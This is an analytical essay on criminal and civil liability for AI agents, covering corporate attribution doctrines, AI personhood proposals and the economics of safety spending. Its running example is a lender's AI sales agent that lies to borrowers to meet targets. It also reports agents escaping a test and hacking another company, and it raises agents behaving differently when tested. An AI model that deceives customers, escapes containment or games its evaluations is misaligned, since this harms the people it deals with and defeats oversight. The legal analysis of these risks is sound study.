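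The closest authority is the Law Commission (2025), which advises on law reform in England and Wales. Its discussion paper *AI and the Law* describes a hypothetical company that lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that false statements persuade more investors, and it sends them without anyone checking. A company commits a crime if it makes such statements knowingly or recklessly. The Commission assumes that the company "made" the statements, so the prosecution would still have to prove its state of mind. Nobody at the company knows that any particular statement is false. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk and an unreasonable decision to take it, which would be hard to prove if the risk had seemed remote. If the prosecution could not prove knowledge or recklessness, nobody would be guilty.

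The Commission does not claim that such gaps are certain. It cites one academic, Dsouza, who thinks criminal law can already cope with AI, at least in the medium term. It also points out that people and companies already cause some harm without being liable, so a gap is not necessarily a fault in the law. The lender's customers could still bring civil claims, so the lender's acquittal would not by itself create an accountability gap.

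The AI agent itself would probably not count as a senior manager, even if it did a senior manager's work by running the lender's whole sales operation. The Act requires "an individual", a word that statutes ordinarily use for a human being and not for a company. The senior manager must also commit an offence, and the Law Commission notes that AI systems cannot be prosecuted because they have no legal personality. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, says that an AI is "not an employee, much less a senior manager". Legal personhood alone would not make an AI a senior manager, since a new kind of legal person would still not be an individual.

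The older rules do not help much either. The lender gave its agent wide discretion, and Lord Reid accepted that a delegate with full discretion could act as the company, but he was describing a living person with a mind. *Meridian* is slightly more helpful, because a court could in theory decide that Parliament meant to treat an AI agent's knowledge as the company's. That would greatly extend a case about a human officer's knowledge, and no court in the cases discussed here did so.

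A company could lower its risk of a fraud conviction by removing the person who checks its AI system's statements. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) describes a finance director who approves an AI-drafted announcement that a big project has become a profitable contract. The director knows that nobody has signed the contract, but assumes that the company could blame any error on the AI system. WilmerHale thinks the AI's role in the error would be largely irrelevant, because the director approved the statement and the company published it. The director could well be guilty of fraud and, as a senior manager, could make the company guilty too. If the company had let the AI system publish announcements without approval, there might have been no dishonest human to make the company guilty.

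That strategy would not always work. A person commits fraud by false representation if they dishonestly make a statement, for gain or to cause loss, knowing that it is or *might be* untrue. WilmerHale argues that a manager may have had that knowledge if they understood an AI system's limitations, saw a real risk that a statement was misleading and chose not to check it. The lender's head of sales might have it too, after reading reports of agents that lied to meet their targets. This knowledge is easier to prove now than when the Law Commission wrote in July 2025, because developers have since published reports of many incidents. But a prosecutor would still have to prove dishonesty, and knowing that AI agents sometimes lie is weaker evidence than approving a particular lie.

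In *Tesco*, the careless employee ranked too far below the board for the carelessness to count against the company. Parliament has since extended the group whose guilt counts as the company's from directors to senior managers, but an AI agent is outside that group however much authority it has. Delegating work to an agent may therefore reopen the accountability gap. The lender would escape because the law does not treat its agent as capable of guilt, not because anyone had blamed the agent instead, so this would not be displacement.

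Some legal systems look for a company's fault in the way it operates. Under Australia's Criminal Code Act 1995, a court can find that a company authorised or permitted an offence if its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to it. The lender's practice of setting a sales target and never checking how its agent met it might be enough. Horder rejects this approach, partly because a culture is a continuing state of affairs, whereas a crime such as fraud needs a particular act. The objection seems weaker for an AI agent, since each lie is a particular act. If the court treated the agent's messages as the lender's own, the lender's culture would be needed only to prove the guilty state of mind.

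### Failure to prevent fraud

The 2023 Act also created an offence that does not depend on senior managers. Under section 199, a large organisation is guilty of failing to prevent fraud if an "associated person" commits a listed fraud offence intending to benefit the organisation. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the associated person committed the fraud, but they do not have to charge that person or show that anyone senior knew. Horder stresses that the company answers for its own failure, so this is not vicarious liability.

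An associated person is an employee, agent or subsidiary of the organisation, or anyone else who performs services for it or on its behalf. The lender's AI agent performs services for the lender, but it is not a person in law, so under the present rules it almost certainly cannot be an associated person. The Law Commission says an associated "natural person" has to trigger this kind of offence. The Act's definition is broader because it includes subsidiaries, which are companies rather than humans. That would matter if the law ever recognised AI agents as persons.

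If the lender hired an A-corp to sell its loans, the A-corp would be performing services for the lender and so could be an associated person. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the A-corp had committed fraud. Under section 250, that would require a dishonest human senior manager, and a company run by AI agents might not have one. Personhood would therefore not solve the original problem unless Parliament also accepted that an AI system could be dishonest.

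English courts assess dishonesty by establishing what the defendant knew or believed, then asking whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. Jurors could apply their own standards to an AI agent's sales talk, but they would need evidence of what the agent knew. Records showing that it had read a loan's true terms just before misstating them would provide some of that evidence.

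If the law took both steps, the lender would be guilty of failing to prevent its agent's fraud unless it could prove that its procedures were reasonable. That would be hard to prove if its managers had never looked at how the agent was meeting its target. Treating the agent as a wrongdoer would make the lender easier to convict, which counts against the argument that blaming AI systems lets companies escape responsibility. None of the lawyers cited here has put the point this way. It is an inference from how the offence works, and it depends on changes that Parliament has not made.

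Even then, the offence would leave out many cases. It applies only to organisations that meet at least two of three conditions: a turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million and more than 250 employees. A lender that had replaced most of its staff with AI agents would have to exceed both financial thresholds to be covered. The offence covers fraud but not, for example, hacking. It would probably not apply to the lab, because the agent was performing services for the lender and lied to raise the lender's sales.

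Recognising AI agents as wrongdoers could also help companies in other cases. Tesco's defence depended on having "another person" to blame, and Lord Reid noted that Parliament had included such defences in a growing number of laws. An AI system with legal personhood could be that other person. The Law Commission expects that some defendants may argue that an AI system's unpredicted output broke the chain of causation between their conduct and the harm. That argument might be more persuasive if the law treated the system as a wrongdoer. But Tesco had to name Clement and also prove that it had taken care. If a defence requires both, a careless company cannot escape liability just by naming its AI agent.

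Parliament could also hold companies to account without deciding whether an AI system can be guilty. Horder would have preferred a wider offence of failing to prevent serious crime, and argues that allowing sound procedures as a defence gives companies a reason to improve them instead of covering up offences. Slabe proposes a version for AI in response to a July 2026 incident, in which agents powered by OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and Redwood Research found that around 700 agents took part. Slabe argues that a human who did the same would have committed several crimes, but that no offence squarely fits what happened. Section 250 now covers computer misuse. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that a company might be guilty of this if a senior manager directed or authorised the intrusion, but Slabe's account does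 not mention any manager who did.

Under Slabe's proposal, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed it. They would not have to prove that the system knew or intended anything. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe describes this as in substance a negligence offence, but one where the company must prove it took care because it holds the evidence. In the lender's case, the offence could apply to the lab, because Slabe counts public release as deployment. It would not apply to the lender, which deployed the agent but did not develop the model.

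## Company guilt through any employee or through combined knowledge

Under respondeat superior, the US form of vicarious liability, a company is guilty if any employee, however junior, commits a crime in the course of their job and at least partly to benefit the company. The lender would be guilty if a salesperson lied to its customers to meet a target, even if every director was honest.

### The railway and the sugar rebates

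The rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). In 1904 the railway's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was usually 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed by letter that a Detroit dealer would pay 18 cents, because the dealer might otherwise have brought the sugar in by water. The railway collected the full rate and later refunded the difference, which was a crime under the Elkins Act of 1903. A jury convicted the railway and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, and the trial court fined the railway $108,000 and Pomeroy $6,000.

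The railway objected that its board had never authorised a crime and that the fine would fall on innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court answered that civil courts already made companies pay for wrongs that their agents committed at work and for the company's benefit, even when the agents disobeyed express orders. The Court said that applying this principle to crimes went "only a step farther". The managers had authority to set rates, so the railway had to answer for what they knew and intended when they did so. The Court accepted that a company cannot commit some crimes, but saw no reason why it could not be guilty of purposely doing what a statute prohibited.

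Suppose a junior analyst at the lender reads some of the AI agent's conversations, sees that it is lying, and gives it more customers to contact because the lies sell loans. The analyst is probably guilty of fraud, and under American law so is the lender. In England the analyst would be too junior to make the lender guilty under section 250, and prosecutors would have to use the offence of failing to prevent fraud instead.

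If no human at the lender knew about the lies, respondeat superior does not make the lender guilty. American courts treat software as a tool, and people are responsible for what they do with their tools. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, gives the example of a driver who cannot escape a reckless driving charge by saying that the car hit the pedestrian. The same reasoning worked against two companies that conspired to fix poster prices on Amazon. One programmed its software to find the lowest price among competitors outside the conspiracy and go just below it, and the other set its software to match the first company's price. The software then ran the conspiracy with little human help, but people had designed it to do so, and the Department of Justice charged executives of the companies.

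Treating the agent as a tool makes its messages the lender's own statements, much as the Law Commission assumed for its hypothetical company. But a tool can't know anything, so the lender commits fraud only if someone there knew the statements were false.

Diamantis says that looking for a guilty programmer seldom works. The programmers often work for another company, and they may have made no mistake, because the harm can come from an unexpected interaction between one company's software and another company's use of it. When a large team wrote the software, the harm may result only from everyone's code combined.

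### What the Bank of New England knew

Under the aggregation doctrine, American courts can sometimes find that a company knew something no single employee knew, by adding together what its employees knew. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a First Circuit decision about cash withdrawals.

Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

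The crime was a *wilful* failure to report, so prosecutors had to prove that the bank knew of its duty and specifically intended to break it. The trial judge told the jury to add up the employees' knowledge, so that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". McDonough and two head tellers were acquitted, but the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts.

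The bank argued on appeal that the instruction let jurors convict it for nothing worse than poor internal communication. The First Circuit upheld the instruction. Large companies divide their work, and the knowledge that goes with it, into small pieces. The judges reasoned that a company should not escape liability because no one employee knew enough to understand what was going on.

The trial judge told jurors they could find that the bank had acted wilfully if one employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". For the second, they were to look at how the bank had informed its staff of the law, checked that they followed it and responded to warnings. The judge did not tell jurors to add up the employees' intentions.

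Later courts have also been more willing to combine employees' knowledge than their intent. If one employee knows that a customer has just withdrawn $12,000 and another knows that the bank must report such withdrawals, the bank has all the information it needs to file the report, and it would have filed one if the two had talked. But if three employees each have an innocent purpose, a court that combined these into a guilty one would be punishing the company for a purpose that nobody had.

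The case supports aggregation less strongly than its wording suggests. A former teller testified that a head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals had to be reported and once chose not to file a report because he was "a good customer". If the jurors believed this, they could find both the knowledge and the intent in one employee and did not need to combine what several employees knew. However, the same jury acquitted that head teller.

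### Could a court add what the AI agent knew?

Suppose the lender's agent tells customers that they can repay a loan early without a fee, which is false. Information about the lie could be spread across several people and the agent:

| Fact | Who or what had it | Could a court count it as the lender's knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| The loan has an early-repayment fee | The loan manager | Yes |
| The agent told customers there was no fee | A complaints clerk, if customers complained | Yes |
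| The agent told customers there was no fee | Only the agent's records, if nobody complained | Probably not |
| Denying the fee raised sales | Only the agent's records | Probably not |
| The model tends to lie when told to raise sales | A tester at the lab | No, unless the lab told the lender |

If customers complained, a court could combine what the clerk and the loan manager knew and treat the lender as knowing that its agent's statements were false, even though neither employee knew this. If nobody complained, the only evidence of what the agent said would be in records that no human has read. *Bank of New England* was about what employees knew, and the agent is not an employee, so a court would have to extend the doctrine to cover what is in those records.

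Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes such an extension. A company would know whatever its people and systems could find out quickly and reliably. Every method of finding a fact would get a score:

score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + search time ÷ reference time)

The error rate combines the chances that the search misses something, that a language model misreports the results, and that a check on the answer fails. The company knows the fact if its best method scores above a threshold, which depends on the legal standard and the stakes.

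As an invented example, suppose the reference time is 24 hours and the threshold is 0.8. If the lender's software could search every conversation for false statements about fees in one hour, with a 10% error rate, the score would be 0.86, and the lender would count as knowing about the lies. If its staff instead needed 60 days to read the conversations themselves, the score would be 0.02, even if they made no mistakes.

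The outcome depends on a reference time and a threshold, and no law sets either. A search that takes an hour also helps only someone who has thought to run it. And since better software raises the score, a lender could protect itself by buying worse software or deleting its records. Perrier's partial answer is that refusing to run a quick search could count as wilful blindness, a deliberate choice not to find out. This fits existing law better than the formula does, since the judge in *Bank of New England* also let jurors infer knowledge from conscious avoidance. But it would not cover a lender where nobody suspected anything.

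A court that pooled all this knowledge would still not have found fraud, which also requires an intent to defraud. Neither the loan manager nor the clerk intended to deceive anyone. Flagrant indifference might be enough to convict the lender of a regulatory crime, such as a wilful failure to disclose fees. But the First Circuit justified that test with decisions about federal regulatory statutes, so prosecutors could not simply apply it to fraud.

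### Making the agent part of the company

*The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis, 2020) proposes a way to stop companies from escaping liability by handing decisions to algorithms. It borrows a philosophical theory that a person's mind includes any outside aid that sufficiently assists their thinking, such as a calculator or a rolodex. By analogy, a company's mind would include its algorithms. Courts would infer the company's guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, whether humans or algorithms produced it.

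This would make the agent's records part of the lender's mind. Stored facts can naturally be treated this way, because a company's files help its staff think, as a rolodex helps its owner. The approach fits the agent's aims less well, since the agent decided to lie without helping anyone think. Patterns of conduct can also mislead. An agent that had misread the loan terms and an agent that was deliberately hiding the fee would both repeat the same false statement to thousands of customers.

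Diamantis makes a separate proposal for the guilty act, based on why companies answer for their employees. Companies control their employees and benefit from their work, and they also control and benefit from algorithms. Control means the power to design an algorithm, modify it, override its decisions or switch it off. Liability based on any of these powers alone would go too far, so the company must also benefit from the algorithm. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) develops this into a model in which a company that substantially controls an algorithm and substantially benefits from it is liable "just as if the algorithm were a human employee".

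The lender plainly meets this test because it chose the agent's task, could switch the agent off and kept the revenue. The model is attractive because judges could use the existing rules about employees without waiting for a legislature. But those rules attribute an employee's guilt to the company, and it is unclear what guilt an algorithm has to attribute. In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) is cautious about the general approach. He sets out criteria that any model of vicarious liability for AI should meet, including good outcomes and realistic prospects of adoption, and finds that most available models fail.

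In *Forms of Robot Liability*, Weigend sees the same benefit in treating a company's robots like its employees, since the company would have a strong incentive to program and monitor them well. But he doubts that a court can transfer blame from a robot to a company when robots do not make blameworthy decisions. The transfer would work only if any harmful act by a robot made the company guilty. Such a rule would be hard to reconcile with European ideas of criminal justice and might discourage useful technology.

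Weigend would instead punish the company for being badly organised. A company would be guilty if it used an AI system without making sure it worked properly, and if it could have avoided the harm by taking proper care. Prosecutors would have to prove at least negligence, as they might against the owner of a dog known to bite. Austria similarly holds a company liable for a human employee's crime if diligent management could have prevented it or made it much harder to commit.

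Weigend's rule is meant for harm that nobody can trace to a particular human, including malfunctions that experts cannot explain. It may be just as hard to prove that better supervision would have prevented such harm. The lender's case is easier, because anyone who read a sample of the agent's conversations would have found the lies. The lender would still be guilty of bad supervision and not of deceit, so a fraud conviction would misdescribe what it did wrong. The separate statute Weigend calls for could give the offense a more accurate name.

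### Did the agent know it was lying?

Some of these proposals need a way to tell a lie from a mistake. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest one while considering whether to punish AI systems themselves. They discuss what they call "Hard AI Crimes", where a machine does what would be a crime for a human and prosecutors cannot identify any guilty person. One case that comes close is the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin each week at an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The Swiss police seized it and later returned everything except the Ecstasy to its creators.

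Abbott and Sarch argue that a court could assess an AI system's state of mind from its behaviour, with experts explaining how such systems work. A system has the purpose of causing an outcome if it watches for ways to make that outcome more likely and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. It knows a fact if it reliably behaves as though the fact is true, for instance by affirming it when asked and changing its plans if it learns that the fact is false.

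These tests could show whether the lender's agent lied or misread the loan terms. An agent that had misread them would tell everyone there was no fee. If the agent told a compliance officer the correct fee but told hesitant customers there was none, except when they had the contract in front of them, it would satisfy the test for knowledge and probably the test for purpose. Investigators could run such tests on a copy of the agent, which they cannot do with a human suspect, though the copy might behave differently if it recognised the test.

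Despite making this case, Abbott and Sarch conclude that the law should not punish AI systems. Punishment could confuse the concepts of criminal law, harm innocent people who own or rely on the system, and lead to demands for AI rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people and, if necessary, expanded civil liability.

One tentative proposal shows how punishing an AI system could shift blame away from people. A court could treat a system as reckless if its developers had been reckless in designing or testing it. But the court would then already have someone to hold responsible. Attributing the developers' recklessness to the system would add nothing to the case against them, and it would give prosecutors a second defendant that could not hire a lawyer.

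Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, reason in the opposite direction. They would leave AI systems as property, with no legal personhood, and use what a system did as evidence about the people behind it. A court would examine three things:

- The goals the system pursued, as a proxy for intent.
- What it could predict, as a proxy for foresight.
- The safeguards built into it, as a proxy for the care that people took.

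The court would then draw a causal graph linking the AI system to its developer, anyone who had trained it further, the deployer and the user, and divide responsibility among them.

Evidence about safeguards seems the most useful. If the lender's agent had no check on what it told customers about fees, somebody at the lender or the lab left that check out, and a court can ask whether that was reasonable. Inferring human intent from an AI system's goals is riskier. The agent pursued sales, which the lender wanted, but it lied to get them, which the lender may not have wanted. AI agents are hardest for the law to handle when their aims differ from those of the people who built and used them, and in those cases the agents' aims are poor evidence of what those people intended.

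### A link to the company, or the end of the inquiry

Two courts could both find that the lender's agent knew about the fee and lied about it. If one court attributes the agent's knowledge and purpose to the lender, it can fine the lender, which might escape liability today. If the other convicts the agent, orders its deletion and closes the case, nobody finds the analyst who saw the lies and gave the agent more customers, and both the analyst and the lender are more likely to escape liability.

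The railway case offers some historical evidence of what happens when the law punishes only the agent. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that nobody could enforce the laws against rebates effectively while only individuals faced punishment, because the rebates benefited their employers. The Elkins Act therefore made an employee's act the act of the railway "as well as of that person". Pomeroy's act made the railway guilty too, and he remained guilty himself. The Court was drawing on general experience, not measurements, but its point should apply more strongly to AI agents. Pomeroy at least had to pay $6,000, whereas the lender could replace a deleted agent within minutes.

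A company can be held at fault for what an AI agent does without anyone making the agent a defendant. The Bank of New England was found guilty although its head tellers were not, so a company can be convicted even if the people who acted for it are not. A legislature could provide that an agent's knowledge counts as its deployer's knowledge without giving the agent any legal status. That would remove one reason for suing AI agents directly, at least where a solvent company deploys them. Ownerless agents would still need a different rule.

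A law that names an AI system as the wrongdoer can support a case against the company or help the company avoid liability. Since 2016, Michigan law has treated an automated driving system as the driver of the car when deciding whether the car obeyed traffic laws. Weigend cites a commentator who concludes from this that manufacturers should be liable for crimes that their vehicles cause. But a company whose employee was sitting in the car could use the same provision to argue that its employee was not driving. The law also needs a rule that specifies who is responsible for what the system does as the driver.

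### Offences that need no guilty mind

Prosecutors can avoid these difficulties if the offence does not require knowledge or intent. For an offence of negligence, they would have to prove that the lender took less care than a reasonable company would, perhaps because it never read any of the agent's conversations. For a strict liability offence, they would have to prove only that the lender made a false statement to a customer. The offence in *Tesco v Nattrass* was of this kind, with a defence for companies that had taken precautions. A court would not need to establish what the agent knew for either type of offence, and the lender could not avoid conviction by showing that only the agent was dishonest.

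A drawback of strict liability is that it treats a careful company the same as a reckless one. Diamantis notes that strict liability crimes are the exception in American law, and Abbott and Sarch worry that convicting AI systems without fault would dilute the criminal law's message of condemnation. If the lender were convicted on the same basis, the public would also learn little from the conviction about how badly it had behaved. A negligence standard keeps some of the message of condemnation and, like the procedures defence that Horder favours, rewards companies for taking care.

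Product liability, the strict civil rule for defective products, would do little to help the lender's customers. Diamantis points out that it clearly applies only to physical harm, and these customers lost money. They were also consumers of loans, not of the lab's software. If the lender had built the agent itself and not sold it, the agent might not have counted as a product.

### Whether any of this reaches the lab

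Respondeat superior most naturally applies to the deployer, here the lender, because the agent was doing the lender's work for the lender's benefit. The lab would be guilty if one of its own employees had committed a crime for it, for example by training the model to deceive borrowers, but that did not happen in this case.

Both companies might meet the test of control and benefit. The lab designed the model, can modify it, and earns fees whenever the lender's agent runs. It is debatable whether those fees are a substantial benefit from this particular agent. If they are, a lab with thousands of business customers could be criminally liable for what its model did for any of them, including customers who had misused it. Weigend leaves the equivalent question open for a self-driving car, where the designer, manufacturer, programmer, seller and corporate owner are all candidates. Mukherjee and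 Chang include developers, and their method suits cases where several companies contributed, but it helps to allocate fault only after a court has decided what duties each company owed the victim.

Combining employees' knowledge helps least in a case against a lab. The lab's tester knew that the model tends to lie when told to raise sales, and the lender's managers knew that they had told it to raise sales. Anyone who knew both facts would have expected lies. But the tester and the managers worked for different companies. Under *Bank of New England*, a court adds up only what one company's employees know, so each company could truthfully say that it didn't know both facts.

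Under an offence of negligence, a court could deal with this split by asking whether the lab should have warned its customers. Once warned, the lender would have both facts, and its managers would find it much harder to explain why they had never checked what the agent was saying.

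## Who pays, and the incentive to spend on safety

Warning the lender that the model tends to lie would cost the lab almost nothing. Retraining the model would be expensive, and the lab has a financial reason to do it only if it expects to save more than it spends. Economists have a standard model of this choice. A company spends an amount x on safety. The probability of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The total expected cost to society is

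x + p(x) × h

The best amount of safety spending minimizes the total of that spending and the expected harm that remains. Spending reaches this amount when another dollar would no longer prevent more than a dollar of expected harm. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes bears the whole total, so self-interest leads it to spend the right amount. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) recommends strict liability for AI companies partly for this reason.

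Suppose the lab could spend $300,000 retraining the model to cut the chance of a $10 million harm from 10% to 5%. Retraining would prevent $500,000 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. If the lab has to pay for any harm in full, it saves that $500,000 itself, so it retrains the model.

Now suppose customers can sue only an AI entity, such as an A-corp, which the lab has set up with $1 million. The lab can lose no more than that $1 million, so halving the risk saves it only $50,000, and it does not retrain the model. The entity would need $6 million for the saving to match the cost of retraining. If the lab stays liable for the $9 million that the entity cannot pay, halving the risk saves the lab another $450,000, and retraining is worthwhile again.

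| Whom customers can sue | Most they can recover | Expected saving from retraining | Worth $300,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | $10 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| Only an AI entity with $1 million | $1 million | $50,000 | No |
| Only an AI entity with $6 million | $6 million | $300,000 | Just breaks even |
| The AI entity for $1 million and the lab for the rest | $10 million | $450,000, plus $50,000 through the entity | Yes |

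The last row would change if the lender had put $5 million into the entity, because the lab would then be liable only for the other $5 million. Retraining would save each company $250,000, so neither would pay for it alone, though they could agree to share the cost. Giving an AI entity more money can therefore weaken its developer's incentive to spend on safety if the money comes from someone else.

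The model is crude, because nobody could measure an AI agent's chance of defrauding customers this precisely and companies worry about more than damages. If a scandal would also cost the lab $5 million in lost business, retraining would save it another $250,000 on average, just enough for retraining to break even when only the $1 million entity is liable. But Weil points out that market pressure does little to protect people who aren't customers, since they have no business to take elsewhere.

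### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they do

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects its behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes them liable for $30,000, because they lose everything either way. In a later paper, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the cost that such a person or company faces as

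x + p(x) × min(y, h)

where y is its assets and min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. Under strict liability, companies with very few assets take no care at all in Shavell's 1986 model. Above a certain level of assets they take some care, and they take more as their assets grow.

A shortage of assets also makes companies too willing to take on dangerous activities. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. The lab's $1 million entity is in the same position. Without retraining, its agent causes $1 million of harm on average, but the entity expects to pay only $100,000, so it would put the agent to work for any gain above that.

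Shavell found that companies with few assets take more care under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Under strict liability, retraining halves the chance that the entity will have to pay. If a court would treat retraining as reasonable care, an entity that retrains owes nothing under a negligence rule. The choice is then between spending $300,000 and running a 10% risk of losing all its assets, so $3 million of assets is enough to make retraining worthwhile, compared with $6 million under strict liability.

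That advantage depends on courts asking about the right precautions, and Weil expects their questions to be fairly narrow. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil thinks courts would similarly ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built that kind of system. A court would probably ask whether anyone had checked the sales agent's conversations, but it might never ask whether a model that lies under pressure to sell was ready for sale.

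### Entities without owners

An owner with $1 million at stake has at least some reason to take care, but *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) describes legal entities with no human owners or controllers. The law professor Shawn Bayern had shown how someone might create them. A person sets up two limited liability companies, writes into both operating agreements that an AI system is in control, makes each company a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, so the rules about companies without members do not apply, but neither has a human member.

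By LoPucki's definition, the founder of such an entity gives up ownership and control when it starts operating. The founder can still choose its goals beforehand, including paying its surplus to the founder. It would then be rational for the founder to have the entity pay out its profits quickly and keep little in reserve for victims.

LoPucki calls these entities "impossible to punish". They could set up more entities like themselves, move to another jurisdiction and hide the fact that no human was in charge. When LoPucki wrote, most American states did not ask who owned the companies they registered. LoPucki worries mainly about crime, terrorism and threats to humanity, but the same features would also help a founder who only wanted to avoid paying damages.

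A human may still be liable when an entity has no owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI-run company called Orphan, Inc., and a business called Parent that created the AI and profits from it. Parent could be liable for careless training or supervision, and a court could also hold it strictly liable for what Orphan's AI did. Such companies may not be allowed to last long anyway, since it is uncertain whether they can lawfully continue beyond a 90-day grace period. Holding Parent liable seems right in principle, and it would restore the incentive in the model. However, victims would have to find Parent first, and an anonymous founder could make that very difficult.

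### Many entities and one model

Owners can also protect themselves, without giving anything up, by splitting a business into many small entities. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents work by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and studies when it is compatible with efficient spending on safety. Zucca starts from the premise that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. To split itself up, an ordinary business has to duplicate managers, staff and offices, while a business run by AI agents can copy the agents.

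Suppose the lender has 100 sales agents and $10 million to back them. If they all belong to one company and a single agent does $10 million of harm, the company can pay in full. If the lender instead splits the same $10 million equally among 100 companies, one for each agent, the victims of any one agent can recover only $100,000. Halving that agent's risk would then save the lender $5,000 instead of $500,000. Grouping the agents in fives would raise the saving only to $25,000, which illustrates Zucca's finding that entities made up of a few units keep most of the protection. Requiring each entity to hold capital in proportion to its business would not help, because the lender's companies would already comply.

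Zucca's other concern is that many entities run on the same model, so a single defect can make all of them do harm at once. Suppose 1,000 unrelated lenders use the lab's model, and each has a 5% chance in any year of a $10 million fraud. If the frauds are independent, an insurer covering all 1,000 lenders can expect about 50 claims a year, rarely many more or fewer, and set premiums accordingly. If every fraud comes from the same defect, the insurer has no claims in nineteen years out of twenty and 1,000 claims in the other. The average is still 50 claims a year, but few insurers could survive paying $10 billion in one year.

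A shared defect also makes the developer's incentive matter most, since only the developer can correct the model for everyone. Yet Zucca finds that under current rules, developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. Zucca compares this to securitization, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. The developer resembles the lender, which made the loans and passed on the risk. The victims resemble investors who cannot price the risk they are taking, except that the victims never agreed to take it.

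Lenders that securitize loans often have to keep at least 5% of the risk, to give them some reason to lend carefully. Zucca concludes that an AI developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, it would have to bear the full harm.

The lab's figures show roughly why. Suppose the lender runs the agent through an entity holding $1 million of the lender's own money, which leaves $9 million of a $10 million loss unpaid. Retraining would save the lender $50,000, so it would pay up to that much extra for a retrained model. If the lab had to cover 5% of the unpaid $9 million, retraining would save the lab another $22,500. The total, $72,500, is far below the $300,000 cost of retraining. The lab would have to cover about 56% of the unpaid loss before retraining paid for itself. A measure that cost $490,000 and prevented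 $500,000 of harm would still be worth taking, but the lab would take it only if it covered about 98% of the unpaid loss. If the lender could not tell a retrained model from an untrained one, it would pay nothing extra, and the lab would need to bear the whole $10 million to have the right incentive.

Zucca's conclusion is a serious problem for proposals that let an AI entity's liability replace its owner's. Arbel and colleagues would keep developers liable for negligence, which covers part of the unpaid loss, but only where victims can prove that the developer was careless. In an example from Weil, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides what it did. The user could not reasonably have discovered this, and the victims may be unable to name any precaution that the developer should have taken. Weil helped to design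 a Rhode Island bill that would make the developer liable in such a case if a human who did the same thing would be liable.

### A jury divides the fault

An AI entity could reduce what the lab pays even if the law kept the lab liable. Suppose the lender's customers sue everyone involved, and the jury assigns 40% of the fault to the AI agent, 35% to the lab and 25% to the lender. The agent has no assets, so how much the customers recover depends on whether the lab and the lender must cover its share, under a rule that has little to do with AI.

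Under several-only liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The lab pays $3.5 million, the lender pays $2.5 million, and the customers don't recover the agent's $4 million share. Under joint and several liability, the customers can collect the whole $10 million from either company, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves. If they divide the agent's share in proportion to their own fault, the lab pays $5.83 million and the lender $4.17 million.

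| Verdict and rule | Lab pays | Lender pays | Customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury may blame only the two companies, in the same proportions | $5.83 million | $4.17 million | Nothing |
| Agent 40% at fault, several-only liability | $3.5 million | $2.5 million | $4 million |
| Agent 40% at fault, joint and several liability | $5.83 million | $4.17 million | Nothing |

Joint and several liability gives the same result as leaving the agent out of the verdict. Under several-only liability, naming the agent cuts each company's bill by 40%. Retraining the model would then save the two companies together exactly the $300,000 it costs. If the jury assigned the agent more than 40% of the blame, retraining would cost more than it saved.

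American states differ in how far they allow joint and several liability, and many have restricted it. For now this matters little for AI agents, because juries ordinarily divide fault among people and companies, and an agent is neither. Legal personhood could allow juries to assign the agent a share of the fault too. In states that restrict joint and several liability, a law that made agents liable "as well as" their developers would then reduce what the developers owe by the agent's share, unless it also required them to cover that share or stopped juries from assigning one. Experiments on blame could help estimate how much fault jurors would assign to an AI agent.

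Under joint and several liability, a company that was 35% at fault can have to pay for everything because the other defendants have no money. The usual complaint that this is unfair to solvent defendants is reasonable when the others are strangers who happened to contribute to the same accident. It is much weaker here because the lab made the agent, the lender put it to work, and either could have given it assets or insurance.

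### What American factories did

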